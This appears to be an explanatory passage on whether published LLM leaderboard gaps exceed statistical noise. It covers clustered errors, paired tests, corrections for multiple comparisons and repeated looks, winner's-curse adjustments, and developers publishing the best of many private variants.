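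Which standard error is correct depends on the subjects the comparison is meant to cover. A buyer whose work has the same mix of subjects as the benchmark can treat the subjects as fixed and ignore the clustering. The clustered standard error is needed if the buyer's work is in other subjects, or if a leaderboard is presented as a measure of general ability.

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) show how much this choice affects a whole ranking. They used results from 15 models on MMLU, with 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. They compared each pair of models with a paired t-test, correcting for the number of tests. A model's best possible rank depends on how many models were significantly better than it, and its worst possible rank on how many were significantly worse.

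When Neuhof and Benjamini counted every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, each model had a single, certain rank. They warn that this analysis, which treats 100 wordings of one question as independent, applies only to this set of results. When they used the 57 subjects as the units, the rank intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. Using the wordings as the units gave clear ranks again, even with only 57 wordings, so the models' order changed much more between subjects than between wordings.

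In 27 of the 57 subjects, the tests could barely separate the models. Virology was one of them, and errors in its questions may be part of the reason. Small samples are another reason, since 100 questions can reveal only large gaps. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest dropping such subjects to make the ranking clearer. The new ranking would cover only the 30 subjects where the models visibly differ, so it would be a narrower claim than a ranking on MMLU.

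Their companion paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), estimates where a model would rank on a subject that the benchmark doesn't cover. It computes a rank interval for each known subject, then forms a new interval from a low value among the lower ends and a high value among the upper ends. On MMLU, they built these intervals from 47 subjects and checked them on the other 10. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a stable rank, while the other models' ranks varied with the subject. The intervals were guaranteed only 45% coverage, and a stricter guarantee would have made them wider.

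## How often do published leaderboard gaps fall within noise?

In audits from 2026, the share of leaderboard gaps that could be noise ranges from about one in twenty to nearly all. Much of that variation arises because the auditors compared different pairs of models and applied tests of different strictness.

### The size of the gap

Kotawala's 40 comparisons of open models, described earlier, used results from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. Eleven of the gaps were unresolved, meaning the benchmark would detect a gap of that size less than 80% of the time.

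| Gap between the two models | Pairs | Unresolved | Median number of items needed, relative to the benchmark's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 | 94 times |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 | 4.2 times |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 0.75 times |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 0.15 times |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0.03 times |

These limits of 2 and 5 points apply to these benchmarks, three of which have fewer than 1,400 items. On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, much smaller gaps can be resolved, but the number of disagreements matters as much as the gap. Two neighbouring gaps in the top ten are almost the same size and get opposite verdicts:

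| Places on MMLU-Pro | Gap | Split | Disagreement rate | Exact p-value | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 points | 352–242 | 4.9% | 0.000007 | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 points | 787–684 | 12.2% | 0.008 | 13,086 |

Four of the nine neighbouring gaps in that top ten are unresolved. Three of them (0.08, 0.10 and 0.22 points) could easily be chance, with exact p-values between 0.13 and 0.87. The fourth, between places 8 and 9, is significant at the 0.05 level but counts as unresolved because the 80% rule in effect requires a p-value of about 0.005. Treating the 14 subjects as clusters raises the unresolved count to six, as described earlier.

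Kotawala also ran four newer models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on a random sample of MMLU-Pro. Of the three gaps between models adjacent in the ranking, only the 2.8-point gap between the bottom two was unresolved. The sample began with 3,000 questions, but Kotawala dropped any on which a model's run failed, leaving 1,350. If runs failed more often on hard questions, the remaining set is easier than MMLU-Pro.

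### Crowded leaderboards

The highest count comes from the largest leaderboard. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) used right-or-wrong results for 395 models on 28,659 items, also from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. They examined 394 claims that a model is better than a neighbour from a different provider, and counted a lead as supported if its z-score exceeded 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at 5%.

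Only three of the 394 claims passed, all at the top of the board. The median z was 0.17, so the typical gap was about a sixth of its standard error. Two equally accurate models would show a larger gap about 87% of the time. Only two claims pass the two-sided threshold of 1.96, because the third has a z of 1.81.

Neighbours on such a board are necessarily close. Suppose, as an invented example, that 395 models are spread evenly over 40 points of accuracy. Neighbours are then about 0.1 points apart, and detecting that gap at a 10% disagreement rate would take about 785,000 items. Yang and Chen found a standard error of 0.40 points for the gap at the top of the real board. If the same standard error applied throughout the invented board, a lead would need to be about 0.8 points, or eight places, to be significant. Comparisons between the 20th and 40th models would then be very reliable, but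 almost no gap between neighbours would be detectable.

When Yang and Chen added more models to their audit of the second version of the leaderboard, crowding left nine of the first 15 claims with a closer neighbour and a smaller gap. In this larger audit, 25 of the top 30 claims failed the one-sided test.

The way a board combines benchmarks also matters. The Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models by the plain average of their accuracies on six benchmarks. The variance of an average of G benchmarks is

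(1/G²) × Σ (variance per item on benchmark g / number of items in benchmark g),

so the smallest benchmarks contribute most of the noise. Yang and Chen measured this on five variants of one Qwen model, using the average of GSM8K, with 1,319 items, and MMLU, with 14,042. GSM8K supplied 9% of the items and 91% of the variance. The 28,659 items on the board therefore give much less precision than a single benchmark of that size would.

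*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows that adding data can make models harder to tell apart. With public datasets alone, 26% of neighbouring models were distinguishable on summarisation and 24% on question answering. The full benchmark adds internal datasets, some with as few as 40 items, and weights all datasets equally. The shares fell to 18% and 5%. Giving the small datasets less weight would restore some precision, but the score would then depend less on the tasks they cover.

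Buyers are most directly affected when the top models are too close to rank. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models on recognising what a user wants. On 500 items, McNemar's test found no significant difference between any two of the top five models, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.34. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that on 12 of 14 benchmarks, several models shared the leading tier, meaning the data left their order uncertain.

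### Leaderboards that use an AI judge

On some leaderboards, another AI model judges which of two answers is better, and its verdict on the same pair can change between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measures how much this matters for ten models on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). The judge compares each model's answer with a fixed reference answer, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins, with ties counting half. Ayyagari kept the models' answers fixed and had each judge repeat its verdicts ten times at temperature zero.

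With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two runs gave different verdicts on about 5% of comparisons. To measure the effect on the ranking, Ayyagari used a paired bootstrap that draws prompts with replacement and then picks one of the ten verdicts for each. Two models next to each other in the ranking count as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked one stays ahead in fewer than 95% of 20,000 draws, which is a one-sided test at 5%. By this criterion, with Gemini as the judge, six of nine neighbouring pairs were indistinguishable on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval.

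Ayyagari then repeated the analysis with only one source of noise at a time:

| Benchmark and judge | Undecided pairs out of nine: only the prompts vary | Only the judge's verdicts vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
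| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The judge's inconsistency alone could leave up to four pairs of neighbouring models undecided, but the choice of prompts already leaves nearly all of those pairs undecided. Adding the judge's noise to the prompt noise changes the number of undecided pairs by at most one.

"Prompt noise" here includes some random variation in the models' answers. Each model answered each prompt only once, so if a model happened to write a poor answer, the prompt counts as one that suits it badly. Collecting several answers per prompt might therefore separate some of these pairs without new prompts.

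Changing the judge affects the rankings more than rerunning the same judge. With Gemini as the judge, the top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs. But Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard. Only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked the Qwen model higher. Favouritism may explain this, but the study also cut off some long answers, and judges may have treated the incomplete ones differently.

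Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings that a reader would expect, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge that evaluated them. An interval calculated from one judge's verdicts does not account for disagreement between judges.

### A small benchmark that separates most of its models

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, found far fewer gaps within noise, even with only 160 tasks. Nine frontier models, acting as agents, attempted each task eight times, doing bookkeeping for ten invented companies. The researchers compared all 36 pairs of models with paired t-tests, adjusted the p-values for the number of tests (the next section explains this step), and found significant differences in 34 pairs.

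Both exceptions are pairs of models ranked next to each other. Muse Spark 1.1 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 5.1, and GLM-5.2 leads Grok 4.5 by 1.9 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 5.4. Three other gaps between adjacent models, of 3.7 or 3.8 points, only just exceed the noise, including Claude Fable 5's lead over Muse Spark 1.1 for first place.

These intervals are surprisingly narrow for 160 tasks. If the tasks were marked right or wrong, Wang's rule of thumb would give a standard error of about 4 points for two models scoring near 50%. The interval for Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol implies about 2 points, which would normally take four times as many tasks.

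Graded scores explain part of the gain. Experts wrote an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, and a model's score is the share it meets. For a given average, right-or-wrong marks have the largest variance possible for scores between 0 and 100%. At an average of 50%, their standard deviation is 50 points, compared with 29 points for scores spread evenly across that range. Partial credit also helps distinguish models on these tasks, because even the best model met every criterion in only 9.5% of its attempts.

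The main score also averages three of a model's eight attempts, which cuts the run-to-run variance to a third. The models' scores range widely, from 24.4% to 56.4%, so the average gap between neighbours is 4 points, compared with less than 1.5 points in the MMLU-Pro top ten excluding its one large jump.

Partial credit is more precise, but it measures something different from complete success. Claude Fable 5 beats Muse Spark by a significant 3.8 points on the share of criteria met. But Muse Spark fully solved 18 tasks at least once that Claude never did, and Claude fully solved 16 that Muse Spark never did (exact p = 0.86). Someone who needs finished accounts therefore has no clear reason to prefer either model.

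The count of 34 is probably somewhat too favourable for two other reasons. The t-tests treat the 160 tasks as independent, although each company supplies 16 of them. Benchek and colleagues also chose the hardest companies from a larger pool, based on the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are on the leaderboard, so other models' leads over them may come partly from this selection. The researchers reply that successors of two of the three models used for the selection rank first and third. This shows that the selection did not push whole model families to the bottom, but not how many points they lost because of it.

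### Why the counts cannot be merged

These audits count different things, so their results can't be meaningfully added, but the published figures allow a rough conversion for neighbouring models. A gap with a z below 1.96 is not significant, and one with a z below 2.80 is unresolved.

| Leaderboard | Neighbouring pairs | Not significant, two-sided | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version, 395 models | 394 | 392 | 393 |
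| MMLU-Pro, top ten | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Arena-Hard, Gemini as judge, ten models | 9 | 6 or 7 | Not published |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini as judge, ten models | 9 | 4 or 5 | Not published |
| APEX-Accounting, nine models | 8 | 2 | At least 5 |

The APEX-Accounting row looks much less reassuring when only neighbouring models are compared. Three of the eight neighbouring gaps passed narrowly, with adjusted p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Their unadjusted p-values must then be above about 0.008, which is too large to meet the 80% rule. Two more neighbouring gaps were not significant, so at least five of the eight are unresolved, a larger share than in the MMLU-Pro top ten. The overall figure of 34 out of 36 is high because the other 28 pairs are not neighbours, and all 28 of those gaps are significant.

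The same effect appears in Kotawala's 40 comparisons, which include every pair of five models. Seven to ten of the gaps are not significant by McNemar's statistic, compared with 11 that are unresolved. An audit of only neighbouring models would have found a larger share of gaps within noise.

The 394 claims are also not independent, because one model can appear in several of them. The audits account for different sources of noise. The bootstrap for AI judges includes variation in the judge's verdicts, while the MMLU-Pro analysis treats each model's single set of answers as fixed. Ayyagari warns that the count of undecided pairs describes one set of models on one benchmark, and that a denser set would produce a higher count.

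### How developers and evaluators report uncertainty

Most benchmark papers don't give readers a way to check whether a gap is noise. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of those papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share that ran tests is lower if some of these papers gave only error bars, though people often cite 16% as that share. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the figure may understate current practice, and it doesn't show that the other 84% reported false differences.

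Recent papers can be much more thorough. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the speed of the code they write, tests all 78 pairs of models and adjusts for the number of tests. It also notes that one of its datasets has only ten problems, so it has little statistical power.

Arawjo criticises unlabelled error bars in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, with examples from both AI companies and independent evaluators. Scale AI calls its plus-or-minus figure only a "range" on its full leaderboard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels its bars as standard errors in only two views of its interactive chart. Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" without giving a confidence level.

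If Anthropic's bootstrap draws only from a model's repeated answers to the same problems, its error bars leave out the noise from which problems were sampled and are too short for claims about performance on similar problems.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on version 4.3 of the index, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 51 and Claude Fable 5 at 50. According to a post in the forum thread *This is really a great achievement*, the firm estimated a 95% interval of less than ±1% for version 4.2, based on more than ten repeats of certain models.

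This interval therefore covers only run-to-run noise. If ±1% means one index point, the margin for a gap between two models is up to about 1.4 points, because both scores vary. A one-point lead, such as Claude Opus 5's over Claude Fable 5, would then be within noise even before allowing for rounding. A two-point lead would exceed that margin but might still disappear on a different set of tasks.

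### Which leaderboards publish item-level results

Some leaderboards give outsiders the item-level results that a paired test needs:

| Source of results | What outsiders can get | Can outsiders run a paired test? |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | Right or wrong for each item | Yes |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, second version | Right or wrong for each item, with restricted access | Yes, with access |
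| HELM (Stanford), MMLU | Each model's answer to each question | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | Which tasks each system solved | Yes |
| MMLU table in Meta's Llama 3 paper | Total scores | No |
| APEX-Accounting | Total scores, the gap for every pair, and ten practice tasks | No |

When only total scores are public, an unpaired test gives a cautious answer. *evalci* applies this test to nine models in the Llama 3 table, whose MMLU scores run from 69.4% to 89.9%. Its count of non-significant gaps between neighbouring models is an upper bound, because a paired test can usually detect smaller gaps. Near 85% accuracy on MMLU's 14,042 questions, a gap must reach 0.84 points to be significant in an unpaired test. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, a paired test needs a gap of only 0.59 points.

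When a gap is small, guessing the correlation is a poor substitute for item-level results. Kotawala raised and lowered every correlation by 0.10 and recalculated the verdicts. This left 9 to 12 of the 40 comparisons unresolved, and two to four of the nine in the MMLU-Pro top ten. Only verdicts on gaps of 4 points or less changed.

A leaderboard can keep its questions secret, so that models can't memorise them, and still publish which numbered items each model solved. Benchek and colleagues instead published the results of their own paired tests, which cover only the nine models they ran. A developer who wants to add another model has to ask them to test it.

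## What changes when the winner was picked from many models?

McNemar's test limits false alarms to 5% when someone chooses the two models before seeing any scores. But leaderboard readers usually find the top model first and then ask whether its lead is real.

Suppose a company tests ten new models against its current one, and all eleven have the same true accuracy. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a candidate named in advance has a 2.5% chance of scoring significantly better than the current model. The best-scoring of the ten candidates has about a 14% chance. If the company instead compares the best-scoring candidate with the worst-scoring one, it will find a significant difference about 63% of the time. The 14% and 63% figures assume that all pairs of models are equally correlated.

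Comparing the winner with the runner-up is safer than comparing it with a model that did not go through the same selection, such as a company's current model, because the runner-up has usually been lucky too. Yang and Chen shifted the results of all 395 models on the first Open LLM Leaderboard to the same average and drew new sets of items 100,000 times. The leader's margin over the best model from another provider reached 1.5 standard errors in 0.17% of the draws.

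### Correcting for the number of comparisons

A researcher who runs 40 tests on equally good models at the 5% level should expect two false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 40 comparisons only p-values below 0.05/40 = 0.00125 count as significant. The chance of one or more false alarms is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

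Holm's method, from 1979, gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many significant differences. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The adjusted p-value of 0.16 for Claude Opus 5's 6–0 win over Opus 4.8 is consistent with this method, which would multiply the original 0.031 by five if it was the second smallest of six p-values.

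The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee, a limit on the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among all the claims a researcher makes. The researcher finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts that comparison and every one with a smaller p-value as significant.

The nine neighbouring pairs in the MMLU-Pro top ten show the difference:

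| p-values, sorted | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth smallest (ranks 5 and 6) | 0.00006 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Sixth smallest (ranks 8 and 9) | 0.008 | 0.0056 | 0.0125 | 0.033 |
| Seventh smallest | 0.13 | 0.0056 | 0.017 | 0.039 |

Bonferroni accepts five leads, while Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg accept six. Holm's method suits a claim that one model is the best, since a single false alarm would spoil that claim. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a researcher scanning many models for promising ones who can tolerate a few mistakes. Its guarantee is less secure on leaderboards, because neighbouring comparisons share a model. A lucky score for that model narrows the gap above it and widens the gap below it, and the usual proof does not cover results that move in opposite directions.

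Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of items needed. In the sample-size formula given earlier, 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. With 40 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction replaces 1.96 with 3.23, which raises the square to 16.6, so each comparison needs 2.11 times as many items. When Kotawala applied this factor to the 40 pairs of open models, the number of unresolved gaps rose from 11 to 14. Two of the three additional gaps were between 2 and 5 points, and one was between 5 and 15. With the Benjamini–Hochberg method, every finding on a gap above 5 points still held.

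The number of items needed rises slowly as the number of comparisons grows. A thousand comparisons need about 3.1 times as many items as a single comparison, and all 77,815 pairs among 395 models need about 4.3 times as many. But the researcher must decide which comparisons to correct for before seeing the p-values. Someone who tests all 45 pairs among ten models and then reports only the nine pairs that are next to each other in the ranking still has to correct for 45.

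### Looking at results as they arrive

Each look at the standings is also another chance of a false alarm. Operators score models in batches, check the standings along the way, stop early when the order seems clear and add items when two models seem close. Stopping when a lead looks decisive tends to overstate it, because luck may have enlarged the lead at that moment. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the standings 200 times. Ordinary 95% intervals for the models' ranks, which are valid for a single look, were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of the runs.

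Tests that allow constant checking work like bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on each item, betting that A will beat B. The gambler wins the stake if only A solves the item, loses it if only B does, and keeps it if the models agree. After b wins and c losses, the gambler holds

(1 + λ)^b × (1 − λ)^c.

If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's money can't grow on average. By an inequality Ville proved in 1939, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore check the total after every item, stop as soon as it reaches 20 units, and still keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

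The best stake depends on the true gap, which nobody knows. Khosravi and Huo therefore average the holdings of five gamblers, who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%. Applied to the invented example, their method gives:

| Invented example: only A – only B | Exact p-value | Average holding |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0.002 | 14.6 units |
| 18–8 | 0.076 | 3.4 units |
| 30–20 | 0.20 | 1.6 units |
| 60–50 | 0.39 | 0.9 units |

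Even a 10–0 split doesn't reach 20 units, although 11–0 would. These figures apply to items drawn from a larger population. For a claim about one fixed benchmark, the evaluator needs to run the items in random order, and the bets account for the items not yet run.

Kotawala estimates that a test of this kind needs about 2.15 times as many items as a single look on a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro. This raises the number of unresolved gaps in the top ten from four of nine to five. The added gap is between ranks 5 and 6, which split 1,680 to 1,454. This lead appears to pass the stricter threshold, although Kotawala writes that it fails. A factor of 2.15 implies a threshold of about 3.3 standard errors, and the lead is 4.0 standard errors. The five gamblers would hold about 600 units. The gap is unresolved because the benchmark would detect a gap of that size slightly less than 80% of the time,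 but the evidence that rank 5 is ahead holds up under constant checking.

Khosravi and Huo extend the bets to a whole ranking. They start with every possible order of the models, including ties, which makes 13 orders for three models and 545,835 for eight. For each order, they average the holdings of the gamblers whose holdings are not expected to grow if that order is true, and they discard the order when the average reaches 20. Any claim that holds in every remaining order is safe to report at any time. The method corrects for the number of comparisons without assuming anything about how the models' results are correlated.

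This method requires a fixed list of models, but a public leaderboard keeps adding new ones, and each must be compared with every model already there. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of update, in which the operator reruns the whole benchmark. When ten models were run 20 times on GSM8K, 9 of the runs ranked them differently from the average of all 20, always because of the same three closely matched models. The paper's method combines a similar form of betting with a Holm-type correction, and it certified 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs. It needs so few runs because its claims cover only the questions in the benchmark, so it doesn't have to account for noise from sampling those questions.

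### How much of the top score is luck

The top-ranked model's score is usually too high, even when that model really is the best. A benchmark score combines ability and luck, and sorting by score moves lucky models up. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the oil. *SOTA or Luck?* simulates two models with true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5%, tested on 500 items. The winner's score averaged 51.5%, while its true accuracy averaged 50.3%. The worse model won 43% of the time.

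The paper estimates this excess from the leaderboard's own item-level results. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks in a snapshot from February 2026, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, and keep all the entries' results on each drawn task together.
2. Rank all 173 entries by their scores on these tasks.
3. Take the entry in first place and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
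4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a score on 500 tasks contains less luck than a score on 268.

The result is the amount to subtract from the first-place score, and the same steps give a correction for every other place. The draws are smaller than the benchmark (268 is 500 to the power 0.9) because luck produced part of the observed gaps between the top entries. Drawing 500 tasks would mean assuming that those gaps are entirely real. In a smaller draw, the noise is larger relative to the gaps, so the way close entries swap places is more like what would happen on new tasks.

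Two agents built on Claude 4.5 Opus tied for first at 79.2%. The method lowers each score by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. Because they tied, the correction is the average of those for first and second place. A sole leader would lose 1.12 points.

The same draws show how certain each entry's rank is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry, which scored 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. Each entry gets an interval that contains the middle 80% of its ranks, and entries belong to the same tier if all their intervals have at least one rank in common. Thirteen entries are in the top tier.

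The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the 13 gains were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. This comparison is rough, because each earlier record was also a winning score that included some luck, and the correction was calculated for the larger leaderboard of February 2026. But a gain below 0.9 points on 500 tasks is a lead of at most four tasks, and even a 4–0 split is not significant on the exact test, as noted earlier. So none of those seven records can have been significantly better than the one before it on a single run of each.

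### How well the correction works

To check the method, *SOTA or Luck?* splits the tasks of 14 benchmarks into random halves, 200 times each. It ranks the entries and calculates the corrections on one half, then scores the same entries again on the other. The corrections reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Both figures are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks, because luck affects scores more when there are fewer tasks.

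In a simulation with known true accuracies, modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score exceeded its true accuracy by an average of 1.41 points before the correction and 0.21 after. The typical size of the error fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, so any single corrected score can still be a point or two off in either direction.

The corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven of the 14 exceeded 1 point:

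| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

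The corrections are largest for the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks, and by the paper's estimate SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the excess to half a point.

The correction for a sole leader on SWE-bench Verified stays between 1.12 and 1.20 points whether the draws treat tasks as independent, keep the mix of software projects fixed or let tasks from one project vary together. Smaller draws would raise it to as much as 1.9 points. The top tier is much less stable. It grows from 13 entries to 29 when the intervals cover 99% of the ranks instead of 80%, and shrinks to four when tasks from one project vary together. The benchmark has therefore not shown that the 13 entries are equal.

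The paper also lists the correction's limits. It uses one fixed set of answers, so it doesn't cover run-to-run noise. It can't detect models that saw the tasks in training, or developers who submitted only their best results. It can also overcorrect when the winner is far ahead. For two simulated models 10 points apart, it subtracted 0.18 points when the true excess was below 0.01.

### Variants that nobody saw

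A developer can also create a winner's curse in private, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Meta tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 in the same period.

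Outsiders usually know neither the number of variants nor how similar they were, so they can't apply a standard correction. Yang and Chen turn the problem around and ask how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. They take the case most favourable to a lucky win, in which every variant is exactly as accurate as the rival. The chance that the best of k variants then leads the rival by at least z standard errors is

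1 − average over H of [Φ((z − √r × H)/√(1 − r))]^k,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and H is a standard normal variable that stands for the luck the variants share. For a given H, the rest of their luck is independent, so the chance that all k stay below z is a k-th power. The correlation r between the variants' leads over the rival rises with the correlation between their scores. The two are equal when each variant's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's, which is typical of models from different providers on this board.

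The lead survives k variants if this chance is at most 5%. The sensitivity curve plots the largest such k against the assumed correlation between variants.

Similarity softens the correction because near-copies give a developer little to choose from. Identical variants would all get the same score, so testing 27 of them would be no better than testing one. Very different variants are lucky on different items, and the best of them benefits from the luckiest draw. The table shows the effect for 27 variants and a correlation of 0.5 with the rival:

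| Correlation between the variants' scores | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 27 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 19 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 1 (identical variants) | 1.64 | 1 |

Only three of the 394 leads between neighbouring models on the first Open LLM Leaderboard pass even the uncorrected test. One is the first-place model's lead, at 2.61 standard errors. Its one-sided p-value is 0.0045, so it still passes after a Bonferroni correction for up to 11 variants, however different they are. If the variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.56, the simplest version of the calculation raises this limit to 17. A stricter version also allows for the effect of the developer's choice on the estimated standard error and the estimated correlation with the rival, and it lowers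 the limit to eight.

The lead in first place stays significant after a search over 27 variants only if the correlation between variants is at least 0.689 in the simple version of the calculation, or 0.849 in the strict one. Yang and Chen measured the lowest correlation within each of 12 public families of related models, and the highest of these was 0.792. The lead would therefore probably not stay significant after a search as large as Meta's, though the models in a private family could be more alike than those in the public ones. On the leaderboard's second version, one lead in the top five is 3.01 standard errors, and it stays significant after a search over 27 variants at a correlation of 0.56 in every version of the calculation.

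The answer depends heavily on measuring the right correlation. For the five Qwen variants described earlier, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.89 between results on individual items but only 0.46 between average scores, because GSM8K supplies most of the noise in the average and is also where the variants differ most. When Yang and Chen also treated MMLU's subjects as a sample, the figure rose to 0.92. The calculation also needs the lowest correlation in the family, not the average, because a single unusual variant gives the developer another real chance of a lucky score.

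On Chatbot Arena, where Meta ran its 27 variants, similarity between variants may not reduce the effective number of independent tries at all. Each variant faces different votes, and Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between the scores of models from one provider. Part of that result comes from how the site calculates scores, but it suggests that 27 variants there count as nearly 27 independent tries.

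The curve doesn't estimate how many variants a developer tested, and it doesn't cover variants the developer built by learning from earlier scores on the same benchmark. A lead that survives shows that at least one variant beats the rival, but that variant may not be the published one. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they tested and how they settled on the list.

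A developer can avoid these assumptions by choosing a variant on one set of items and testing it against the rival on another. The ordinary paired test is valid on the second set because those items played no part in the choice. Splitting 500 items in half makes the standard error of the gap about 41% larger.
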